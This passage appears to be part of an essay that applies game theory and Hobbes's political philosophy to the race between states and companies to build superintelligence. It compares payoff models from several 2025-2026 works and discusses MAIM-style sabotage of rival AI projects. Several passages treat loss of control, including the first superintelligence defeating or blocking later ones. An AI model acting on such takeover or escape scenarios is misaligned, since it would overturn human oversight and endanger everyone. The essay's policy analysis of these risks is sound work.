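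Governments act on the dangers they perceive, so Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to a government that believes superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide a war and that winning the race to build it would be dangerous. A government that believed the first but not the second would want to win, and would be in a prisoner's dilemma. One that believed neither would have no reason to race for superintelligence or to negotiate about it.

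China may not yet accept even the first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this might provoke Beijing to race. Warnings about the dangers of superintelligence may also convince a rival that the technology is worth having.

The three dangers do not apply equally to everyone. Leaders who expected to control the system might not mind a concentration of power, and the threat to liberal democracy gives China's government no reason to hold back, so for China the argument has to rest mainly on war and loss of control. Katzke and Futerman are writing about states, and the argument is narrower still for companies, because a company that won might be among those who gained power. Loss of control is the danger that would hurt a winning company as much as anyone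 else. Developers who take it seriously could be in an assurance game with each other while competing with others who have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as only one of four possible situations. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to race for superintelligence or pause. In "Safe Harmony", both fear an uncontrolled system enough to pause. In "Preemption", both fear a rival's victory more, so both race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. "Trust" is the only situation in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Which situation the states are in depends heavily on how bad they think losing control would be.

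Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing, and they cite opinion polls and warnings from scientists as evidence that people are taking the risk more seriously. This is weaker evidence about the few officials who would make the decision.

### Inspection without a punisher

In an assurance game, an inspector with no power to punish might be enough to make an agreement hold, though Hobbes thought that agreements without force behind them were only words.

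Inspectors need not be very good at catching violations. Suppose a country thinks its rival is equally likely to be restrained or racing, and that inspectors always clear a restrained rival but miss half of all violations. In 100 such cases, they clear all 50 restrained rivals and 25 of the 50 racing ones. A clean report therefore raises the chance that the rival is restrained from one-half to two-thirds, which is just enough to justify restraint in Moehler's example. If restraint required 90 per cent confidence, the inspectors could miss only about one violation in nine.

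Katzke and Futerman think inspection of this quality is feasible. Citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they say the usual obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. They concede that this rules out arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military uses look alike and AI will spread through both. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, since it would need the largest data centres, which other countries can observe from outside. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence, and states could protect some of their secrets by keeping military AI out of the inspected buildings.

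They acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. It is also hard to tell what a data centre is being used for, because, as Gan notes, a developer serves its customers, trains stronger models and does safety research on the same chips. A large data centre is therefore not proof of racing, and inspectors may need to know what is running inside it.

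The results must also be common knowledge, so that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. If inspectors told only Washington that China was complying, Beijing could still worry that Washington distrusted it and was about to race. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states that recognised each other as rational and well informed might need inspectors only at the start. After that, each would understand that the other had nothing to gain by cheating, and fear of war would be enough to keep both compliant.

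Gan's model assumes less benign motives, since each country would gain by advancing in secret if nobody noticed. A pause can still hold without a sovereign, because each country is deterred from cheating by the prospect that the other will find out in time and start racing again. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however. Both countries will support a pause only if the monitoring it needs costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

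A pause becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing and a cheat could catch up faster. In Gan's illustrative example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six over two years, and the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

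## How the size of the shared risk decides the game

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the case for racing implies, if T is greater than R, and an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman argue, if R is greater than T. T depends on how much danger a racer brings on itself, so the two sides could agree about everything else in the game and still reach opposite conclusions. Two simple models show how much danger it takes to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

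### A cost that both countries bear

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two equally capable countries that each choose once, simultaneously, how to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace (restrain) or speed up by putting less effort into reducing risks (race). One country gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology as it spreads. If both countries make the same move, each has an even chance of being first. A country that restrains while the other races is first with probability x, which is less than one-half.

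If either country races, both pay a cost, c. It covers the dangers of haste, including AI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. We can read c as an average, so that a 3 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 3. The payoffs are then:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2.

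| Shared cost | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 5 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 3 | 0.6 | Assurance game |

Only c differs between the rows. A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so racing gains the country 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 before c is subtracted. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. Here c lowers both T and P, whereas the first revision in *Against racing to AGI* lowers only P.

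The level of trust needed for restraint can be calculated from the same numbers. If the rival races, a country suffers the loss c whatever it does, so racing is still better by 2.4. If the rival holds back, racing is worse by c − 2.4. The required trust is therefore 2.4/c, which is 80 per cent when c is 3, 50 per cent when it is 4.8 and 10 per cent when it is 24. When c is just above the threshold of 2.4, peace is possible but very fragile.

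Making the race more dangerous is not the only way to cross the threshold. If the countries agreed to share the benefits of AGI so that the loser got 7 instead of 2, the gain from racing would fall to 0.9. Even the milder cost of 1 would then produce an assurance game, though with a required trust of 90 per cent. (Abraham and colleagues also have a repeated version, in which earnings before AGI arrives affect the choice.)

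### A chance of disaster

In August 2026 Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer, published *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post with a model that separates how likely the disaster is from how bad it would be. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence offers no lesson for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash was attacking, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

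In Papenhausen's model, a country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains W at the expense of the loser, who gets −W. With probability q the winner loses control, and then both countries get −D. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds the AI, nothing happens and both get 0. That gives:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

P contains no W because a country that is equally likely to gain W or lose it can expect nothing from either. Racing alone is better than shared restraint if (1 − q)W is larger than qD. The two are equal when

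q = W/(W + D)

and above that value the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If a disaster is 20 times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, D = 20), the switch comes at 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Required trust is (1 − q)W/(qD), and it falls quickly as the risk rises.

| Chance of disaster | R | T | P | S | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.37 | −0.6 | −1.57 | None is enough |
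| 5% | 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −1.95 | 95% |
| 10% | 0 | −1.1 | −2 | −2.9 | 45% |
| 20% | 0 | −3.2 | −4 | −4.8 | 20% |

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is correct only for someone who thinks a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good. Papenhausen thinks it would be at least nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, and plausibly 99 times as bad, which lowers it to 1 per cent. Papenhausen says an agreement is feasible at these thresholds, but a country exactly at the threshold would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, even odds that the rival will hold back are enough only once the risk reaches about 18 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to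 25 per cent.

Papenhausen also points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. Neither T nor R includes the loser's payoff, so the fear of being dominated cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make cooperation much harder. If losing were ten times as bad as winning is good, with q still at 10 per cent and D at 20, the required trust would rise from 45 to about 82 per cent. Someone in this position does not want to race against a peaceful rival but stands to lose a great deal by mistaking a hostile rival for a peaceful one, which is close to what Hobbes meant by diffidence.

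Developers call what they are doing a race, but that does not settle which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that they are racing but denies that going fast clearly serves even their selfish interests.

### What shared restraint is worth

Abraham and colleagues assume that if both countries hold back, AGI arrives safely and each is equally likely to get it first. Papenhausen assumes that nobody builds the AI in that case, and gives this outcome a value of zero. If its value is R instead, the game changes when the risk reaches (W − R)/(W + D). With W = 1 and D = 20, a pause that led to safe AI for both countries might be worth 0.5, which would lower the threshold from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent. If life without the AI were getting worse and R were −1, the threshold would be 9.5 per cent.

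Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that holding back is dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it succeeds. Launching it at once would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone was above about 97 per cent. This is Papenhausen's formula with very different values. Success gains 1,360 years and disaster loses 40, so the threshold is 1,360/1,400. If a rival's AI would bring the same cures, both players would also prefer a race to never building superintelligence.

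The 97 per cent figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, but restraint can also mean launching later. When Bostrom allows AI to become safer with time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He also counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper.

His argument may influence companies more than governments. Papenhausen, replying to a reader, doubted that government officials were taking life extension into account but thought the heads of AI companies might be. A chief executive who hoped to live for centuries could accept a risk that a defence minister would find unacceptable, and might rush to build advanced AI even without a rival.

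### Whether a second racer adds danger

In both models, one country racing is as dangerous as two. Papenhausen argues that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Abraham and colleagues simply assume that the harm is fixed and suggest that others might relax the assumption.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) shows how much depends on the size of the shared risk. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. In Conitzer's game, a player gains 1 by starting such a process, and each process does expected damage r to each player. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player gets 1 − r for starting alone (T), −r for holding back while the other starts (S), 1 − 2r if both start (P), and 0 if neither does (R).

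When r is 1/4, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock. When r is 3/4, it is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, racing does a player more harm than good whatever its rival does, so restraint is dominant. No value of r produces an assurance game.

If a second process adds no damage, P is 1 − r instead. With r at 3/2, the game becomes an assurance game with a required trust of two-thirds. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, one candle will burn it down. A tenant who lived there alone would never take the risk. But if the neighbour is lighting candles anyway, going without them doesn't reduce the risk.

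Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the second process does half as much extra damage as the first. When r is 3/2, the game is still an assurance game, but the required trust is only one-third, because joining the race now worsens a player's own position. Once r passes 2, restraint is the best choice even if the rival races. The RAND model may therefore overstate how hard restraint is.

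Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which a country that pauses might still finish first, and its AI would be safe. They put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent if the winner raced. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, and at the lower of the model's two settings for technological uncertainty, their equations make racing dominant if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is an assurance game, and above 8.9 each country pauses whatever the other does. But these results depend on a paused country having about an 18 per cent chance of beating one that is racing, which is hard to reconcile with a real halt to development.

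Conitzer's story also helps explain why players might race when both would rather stop. The tenants may have lit tiny candles for years without harm, until one day the shops sold only large ones. The danger has changed, but each tenant still expects the other to light one that evening. AI developers have pushed ahead with weaker systems for years and may likewise expect each other to continue out of habit.

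### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger disaster would not deter anyone once a race is under way. A country ready to deploy AGI compares doing so with letting its rival deploy first. If the rival's AI is equally likely to go wrong, the expected harm from disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out.

Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other, costs 10 to deploy, and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If a disaster would cost each country 200, the expected value of deploying is 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and that of letting the rival deploy is −40. If a disaster would cost 400, the figures are −50 and −80. Deploying is better by 30 in both cases, although both countries would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide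 region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

Tan's algebra is right, and it agrees with the RAND model, in which the size of the shared disaster, c, makes no difference to a country whose rival is certain to race. But Tan leaves out the comparison between racing and shared restraint, where c matters to any country that sees some chance of its rival holding back. With the earlier figures for A, B and x, a c of 240 would justify restraint even if that chance were only 1 per cent.

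Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. But a country that is racing today can stop next month if it sees its rival stop. Tan's assumption is most realistic at the end of a race, when either side could deploy within days and neither would have time to respond. If so, the size of the shared danger can support an agreement reached early but may do nothing for one attempted at the last moment.

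### The risk that each player sees

The players' estimates of the risk determine the payoffs and therefore the game, while the true risk affects what happens after they choose. With W = 1 and D = 20, two governments that both put the chance of an AI disaster at 3 per cent are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true chance is 10 per cent. If both believe the chance is 10 per cent when it is really 3, they are in an assurance game, and their overestimate might keep them from racing.

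Papenhausen recalls that some of the people building the first atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They did the calculations, found the chance was small and went ahead. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were imagining very different outcomes. Two rival governments may not share even the worry that the group had in common.

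Suppose that one state puts the risk at 10 per cent, above the 4.8 per cent threshold, and another puts it at 3 per cent, below it. The worried state has the payoffs of an assurance game, but the confident one has those of a prisoner's dilemma and will race. If the worried state knows this, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of −2 from racing and −2.9 from staying out. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. The worried state would still race even if it raised its estimate to 30 per cent, so the more confident state decides the outcome for both.

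The confident state would also prefer a joint halt, which it values at 0, to a joint race, which it values at −0.6. It might therefore sign an agreement willingly, but it would gain 0.37 by breaking it. To remove that temptation, the worried state would need either a penalty or evidence that raised the confident state's estimate of the risk. Raising that estimate to just 5 per cent would not be enough in practice, because the confident state would then need to be 95 per cent sure that the worried state would halt too.

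Two states that both fear the risk can still end up racing. If both put the risk at 10 per cent, each needs to be at least 45 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it will do the same. If each sees only a 40 per cent chance that the other shares its fear, and expects a state without that fear to race, both will race. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the two states have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, though they acknowledge that real states may not.

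Players may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own system has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 15 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but the required trust rises from 45 to about 97 per cent, because a developer that holds back leaves the race to the rival it considers more dangerous. If each put its own risk at 4 per cent, it would race even against a restrained rival. Tan calls the extra incentive to race a "saviour premium" and shows that it increases with the size of the disaster. The people most afraid of AI could then be the keenest to build it first. This reasoning fits companies founded on a promise of greater safety especially well, but a government that distrusts a rival's engineers could reason the same way.

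In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher expects agreement between the United States and China to become more plausible as AI advances. Today people have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, they will eventually be able to see it in the systems around them. Such evidence could also be common knowledge between the two governments. Tan disagrees, and expects that smaller disasters will deter nobody as long as the winner could still take everything.

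Visible progress may also make winning look more valuable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Papenhausen quotes, argues that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also realise that military and economic dominance was at stake. If a series of alarming incidents raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 3 to 10 per cent, but also convinced them that winning was worth 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 5/25, or 20 per cent. They would still be in a prisoner's dilemma because their estimates would be below the threshold.

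## When two racers are worse than one: the game of chicken

Abraham and colleagues assume that the race does the same harm whether one country joins it or both. But if a second racer adds enough danger, a country does better to give way to a racing rival than to race too, and the game is chicken.

### How much danger the second racer must add

Suppose, as before, that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country that holds back while its rival races has a 20 per cent chance of being first. But now each country's payoff falls by 1 if only one of them races and by 4 if both do.

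| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **A races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country still gets 1.4 more by racing than by holding back too. But if its rival races, the country now gets 2.6 by holding back and only 2 by racing.

In this model, racing improves a country's prospects by 2.4 whatever the rival does. Each country must therefore compare 2.4 with the danger its own racing would add, which gives four cases.

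| | Second racer adds less than 2.4 | Second racer adds more than 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds less than 2.4** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer adds more than 2.4** | Assurance game | Restraint is dominant |

The game is chicken only if the second racer adds more danger than the first did, which is a demanding condition. Conitzer's game is not chicken if the second process does no more extra damage than the first. Papenhausen's view that only the winner's mistakes matter also rules out chicken.

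The condition is easier to meet if most of the danger comes from the rivalry rather than the technology. A country racing alone can stop to investigate when a test goes badly, but two countries in a close race may each feel unable to stop. They also have more reason to fear each other, and so to fight. If the main danger is instead a system that nobody can control, one careless project may be enough to cause disaster, and a second would add little to the risk.

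For the game to be chicken, giving way must also be bearable. If coming second meant domination, and we scored it at −10 instead of 2, racing would improve a country's prospects by 6, and the same costs of 1 and 4 would produce a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Officials who think this way are not playing chicken, even if they fully understand the danger.

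For companies, the crash may also be financial. If two developers borrow heavily to build data centres for the same customers, both may fail to earn back what they spent, so each would like the other to build less.

### Who gives way

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither country chooses at random. In each, one country races and gets 7.4, while the other holds back and gets 2.6. The country that holds back would much prefer the 6 it would get if both held back, but it can't bring that about alone, and if it raced too, it would get 2.

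In the third equilibrium, both countries choose at random. If the rival races with probability q, a country that races instead of holding back gains 1.4 with probability 1 − q and loses 0.6 with probability q. The expected gain equals the expected loss when q is 0.7, so each country races 70 per cent of the time. Both race in 49 per cent of cases, one races alone in 42 per cent, and neither races in 9 per cent. Each country's expected payoff is 3.62.

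In chicken, the more damaging a joint race would be, the less often it happens. If the damage were 10 instead of 4, each country would race 17.5 per cent of the time, both would race in about 3 per cent of cases, and each country's expected payoff would be about 5.4. In a prisoner's dilemma, making a joint race more damaging leaves both countries racing and worse off, as long as the payoffs keep the dilemma's order.

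Trust has the opposite effect in chicken from the one it has in an assurance game. In chicken, a country holds back because it believes its rival will race. If it is 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, it should race, because it will probably get away with it. Inspectors who assured each side that the other was holding back would therefore make mutual restraint less stable.

Each player therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will not swerve. A driver can win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees it in time to swerve. A government might do something similar by signing contracts it cannot cancel, or by telling voters so often that it must win that slowing down would end its leaders' careers. Commitment helps only the player who visibly commits first, and the danger is that both governments will commit at once.

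Seeming reckless also helps. A government that publicly plays down the risks of AI gives its rival reason to think it will never yield, while one that dwells on them suggests that it will. With the original payoffs, a bluffer would have to convince its rival that it was at least 70 per cent likely to race. If the loss from a joint race were 10, 17.5 per cent would be enough. The worse a state expects a joint race to be, the less convincing its rival's bluff needs to be, so a state that takes AI risk seriously is easier to bully.

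Players may also refuse to yield for the sake of their reputation, since a country that gives way over one generation of AI may face the same demand over the next. Hobbes understood this motive, writing in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* that "Reputation of power, is Power", because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems strong.

Brinkmanship is the practice of raising a shared risk step by step until the other side backs down. Neither side has to want or choose the disaster, because each step makes an accident more likely. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example. In 1971, Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. He later wrote *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) with Paul Diesing, and Oye recommends the book in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) for its extended treatment of crisis bargaining in terms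 of payoffs. In an AI race, releasing each new system with less testing than the last would be a form of brinkmanship, whether or not the developer meant it as a threat.

### Hawks, doves and Hobbes

Biologists call a version of chicken "hawk–dove". Two animals want the same thing; a hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats if the other animal escalates. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) describes the most successful strategy as "bourgeois", meaning that an animal fights if it already has the thing and gives way if it is the intruder. Animals that all follow this rule never fight each other.

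The rule needs nobody to enforce it, because an animal that breaks it does worse. Suppose a territory is worth 10, two doves share it equally, and two hawks injure each other so badly that each averages −5. If every animal follows the rule and is the owner half the time, each averages 5. A hawk among them would win 10 as owner but lose 5 as intruder, and so average 2.5. A dove would also average 2.5, because it would get 5 as owner by sharing and nothing as intruder.

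Sugden (2005), in *Property*, asks whether self-interested people without formal law could develop property rules that enforce themselves in this way. The idea comes from David Hume, who thought respect for property grew gradually, as people experienced the inconvenience of violating it. If Hume was right, people could get some of the benefits Hobbes promised from a sovereign without having one.

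This is more a rival to Hobbes's argument than a reading of it. Hausken's *Self-interest and sympathy* (1996) uses chicken, the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma to describe political society, but does so while discussing Hume. Michael Taylor's *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), which defends the possibility of order without a state, places Hobbes's people in a prisoner's dilemma. Slomp and La Manna are unusual in proposing a form of chicken for Hobbes himself.

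Some passages in *Leviathan* support reading the state of nature as a game of chicken. Hobbes thinks that people fear violent death above almost everything, which suggests that mutual war is the worst outcome. In chapter 20, he describes defeated people who promise to obey the victor in exchange for their lives, and he regards the promise as binding. They would rather submit than fight to the death, so for them S (the payoff for yielding when the other side fights) is higher than P (the payoff when both fight).

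Chapter 15 even contains something like the bourgeois rule. If people can neither divide a thing nor use it in common, Hobbes says they should settle who gets it by lot, and he counts first possession as a kind of natural lot. In chicken, such a rule could work without a sovereign. If the two countries in the first table tossed a coin to decide which would race, each could expect 5, which is better than the 3.62 from choosing independently at random. The loser would also have reason to accept the result, because holding back would give it 2.6 and racing would give it 2. (Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to stake its security on a coin, but they might take turns if the prize came in instalments. A rule that always favoured whichever country was ahead would have less appeal to the other.)

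Hobbes did not think his rule would work by itself. In the state of nature he describes, there is no "mine" and "thine". People have only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it, and intruders who come to take a planted field do not retreat.

Hobbes's account of anticipation is an even bigger problem for the chicken reading. In chicken, people who expected to be attacked would do best to submit, not to strike first as Hobbes advises. Schaefer and Sohn add that someone certain of facing an aggressor would have a prudential reason to strike first, even without diffidence. Hobbes's first law also prescribes attack, rather than surrender, in response to attack.

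Chicken describes how Hobbes thought wars end, with the weaker side submitting, better than how he thought they begin. A defender of chicken can argue that anticipation is a way of committing first, like throwing away the steering wheel. Someone who overpowers the neighbours before they are ready leaves them to choose between submission and death, and most will submit. But Hobbes recommends anticipation to everyone, and if everyone is equally quick, they crash. The motives differ too, since Hobbes's modest people strike because they expect others to attack, while players in chicken do so because they expect others to yield.

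### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Like Hobbes, Hendrycks and colleagues distrust agreements with no force behind them, and they expect states to break any unenforced treaty to halt AI development. Since there is no sovereign to enforce one, they rely on the rivals to restrain each other. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would watch each other's AI projects and disable any that looked like a bid for dominance, and because they would all know this, no state would make such a bid.

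The possible attacks form a ladder. A state would start by spying on a developer's staff and communications. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often, and then openly hack a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. The next rung is missile strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, and the last is attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They argue that this is already the default situation between the superpowers, because a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it.

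If sabotage is easy and likely to work, the payoffs change enough to make a different game. Suppose that a successful attack leaves the racer with 4 and the saboteur with 5. Racing alone is worth 7.4 without interference, but its average value falls below the 6 from mutual restraint once the chance of successful sabotage passes about 41 per cent. T is then below R, so the game is neither chicken nor a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of sabotage by a rival deters racing alone, as Hobbes wanted a sovereign's threat of punishment to deter people from breaking their agreements.

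But a sovereign is much stronger than the people it punishes, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate against a country that attacks it. Suppose an attack might start a war worth −20 to each country and otherwise succeeds. A country that tolerates its rival's race gets 2.6, so attacking is better only if the chance of war is below 9.6 per cent. Above that, the threat to attack is a bluff, and the two countries are playing chicken again, this time over sabotage. The racer can press on in the hope that its rival will back down, the rival can insist that it won't, and if both stand firm, both get their worst outcome.

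The game therefore depends on which rung of the escalation ladder a country threatens to use. Quiet hacking might change the payoffs, while a threat to bomb data centres would probably start a game of chicken. The game also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If tolerating the race meant being dominated, with a payoff of −10, an attack would be worth a chance of war of up to 60 per cent. The threat is most believable from a country that would rather fight than give way, but such a country does not have chicken's payoffs.

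In mutual assured destruction, retaliation follows an attack, whereas under MAIM the deterring state strikes before its rival has harmed anyone. That makes MAIM closer to Hobbes's anticipation. Hobbes thought anticipation spread war, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of it will keep the peace. For that to work, states must be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business, and everyone must know what would provoke an attack.

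A state could try to escape the threat by burying its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this would make construction take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during the building work. They would also like states to agree not to bury data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles. Their answer holds as long as advanced AI needs enormous buildings. If that changes, they suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was producing dangerous new models, an idea they call speculative.

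A state might also misread an attack and escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making the escalation ladder public, so that each side knows what a given act means, and building data centres far from cities in case they are attacked. The public ladder fits badly with the paper's support for covert sabotage. The paper points out that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which gives hackers cover. But a developer that blames a bug for a sabotaged run does not learn that racing brings punishment, and one whose run fails because of a real bug may think it is under attack.

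Deciding when an attack would be justified is harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help states spare data centres that only serve customers. But even with perfect inspection, a racer could advance in small steps. If one step lowered its rival's prospects from 6 to 5.7, the rival would not respond with sabotage that left it with 5, even if there were no risk of war. If the rival judged each step separately, it would tolerate the next one for the same reason, and so on until the racer was too far ahead to stop.

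## Repeated play, shortsightedness and miscalculation

Repetition can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. If a country expects its rival to take many more small steps, it can make its own restraint depend on what the rival has done so far, and the rival must then weigh the immediate gain from each step against later losses. A country that instead judges each step separately may never find one worth responding to.

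Suppose two players repeat the first prisoner's dilemma above, with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. Both follow the grim strategy, holding back until the other races and then racing permanently. A player that races first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). It should therefore hold back if it expects at least one more round on average, which is the case if the chance of another round is always at least one-half. For other prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

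This arrangement fails if both players know which round is last. If it is the tenth, nobody can punish racing in that round, so both will race. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the ninth, since both will race in the tenth anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues note that racing in every round is the only equilibrium of such a game.

The folk theorem applies if the players are patient enough and don't know when the game will end. Almost any pattern of play can then be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more on average than it could guarantee itself. Permanent peace qualifies, and so does taking turns to race. Permanent war is also an equilibrium, because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

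The theorem therefore predicts neither peace nor war. If the chance of another round is three-quarters, the players can expect four rounds in all, and the choice between the grim strategy and permanent racing becomes an assurance game with R = 12, T = 10, P = 8 and S = 7. The required trust is one-third. Repetition makes peace possible, so something else must explain why Hobbes's people don't achieve it.

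### Repeated games in *Leviathan*

Gregory Kavka treated the state of nature as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Hobbes's War of All Against All* (1983) and *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), as did Jean Hampton in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* (1981) had already used an indefinitely repeated game to examine whether Hobbes's people would keep an agreement to obey a sovereign. A repeated game fits neighbours who may meet again for years, and Kavka's worry that others will turn on whoever strikes first makes sense only if there are later rounds.

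The best evidence that Hobbes thought this way is his reply to the Foole, who thinks it reasonable for people to break agreements when doing so benefits them. Hobbes answers in chapter 15 that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. People who admit to breaking agreements for gain can join a group only if its members make a mistake, and it is unreasonable to rely on other people's mistakes for one's survival. The penalty is exclusion from future cooperation, and no sovereign has to impose it. E-IR's essay concludes from this passage that peace is attainable under anarchy, and that the usual picture of Hobbes's state of nature is therefore wrong.

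That goes too far, because Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other side has already kept its side of the agreement or where some power can compel both. He gives people a reason only to repay trust, and in the previous chapter he warns that whoever performs first, with no power to compel the other, is at the mercy of an enemy. Eggers expects agreements in the state of nature to become ever rarer as people who perform first and suffer for it learn not to do so again.

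Hobbes also considers a Foole who breaks his word to win a throne. He replies that the rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to rebel. A government that expected AI to put it beyond the reach of any rival would not worry about imitators, and it would no longer need allies. Hobbes's argument for keeping one's word is therefore weakest when the prize is supremacy. It is stronger for AI companies, which will still need customers, suppliers and the goodwill of governments.

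### Hampton's shortsighted people

If cooperation is beneficial in the long run, rational people should be able to achieve it. Hampton argues that many people are shortsighted, and that war results from a mistake in reasoning that leads them to undervalue the benefits of future cooperation. Plata Pineda, in *Jean Hampton's Interpretation of Conflict in Thomas Hobbes' State of Nature*, contrasts this with two older accounts, one based on competition and distrust and the other on the pursuit of glory.

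Zenzinger's *Critical Notice* separates two forms of the mistake. Some people don't realise they are in a repeated game, or can't work out what cooperation would bring them. Others understand this but care so little about the future that they treat each meeting as the only one. Both groups attack, as they would in a single prisoner's dilemma.

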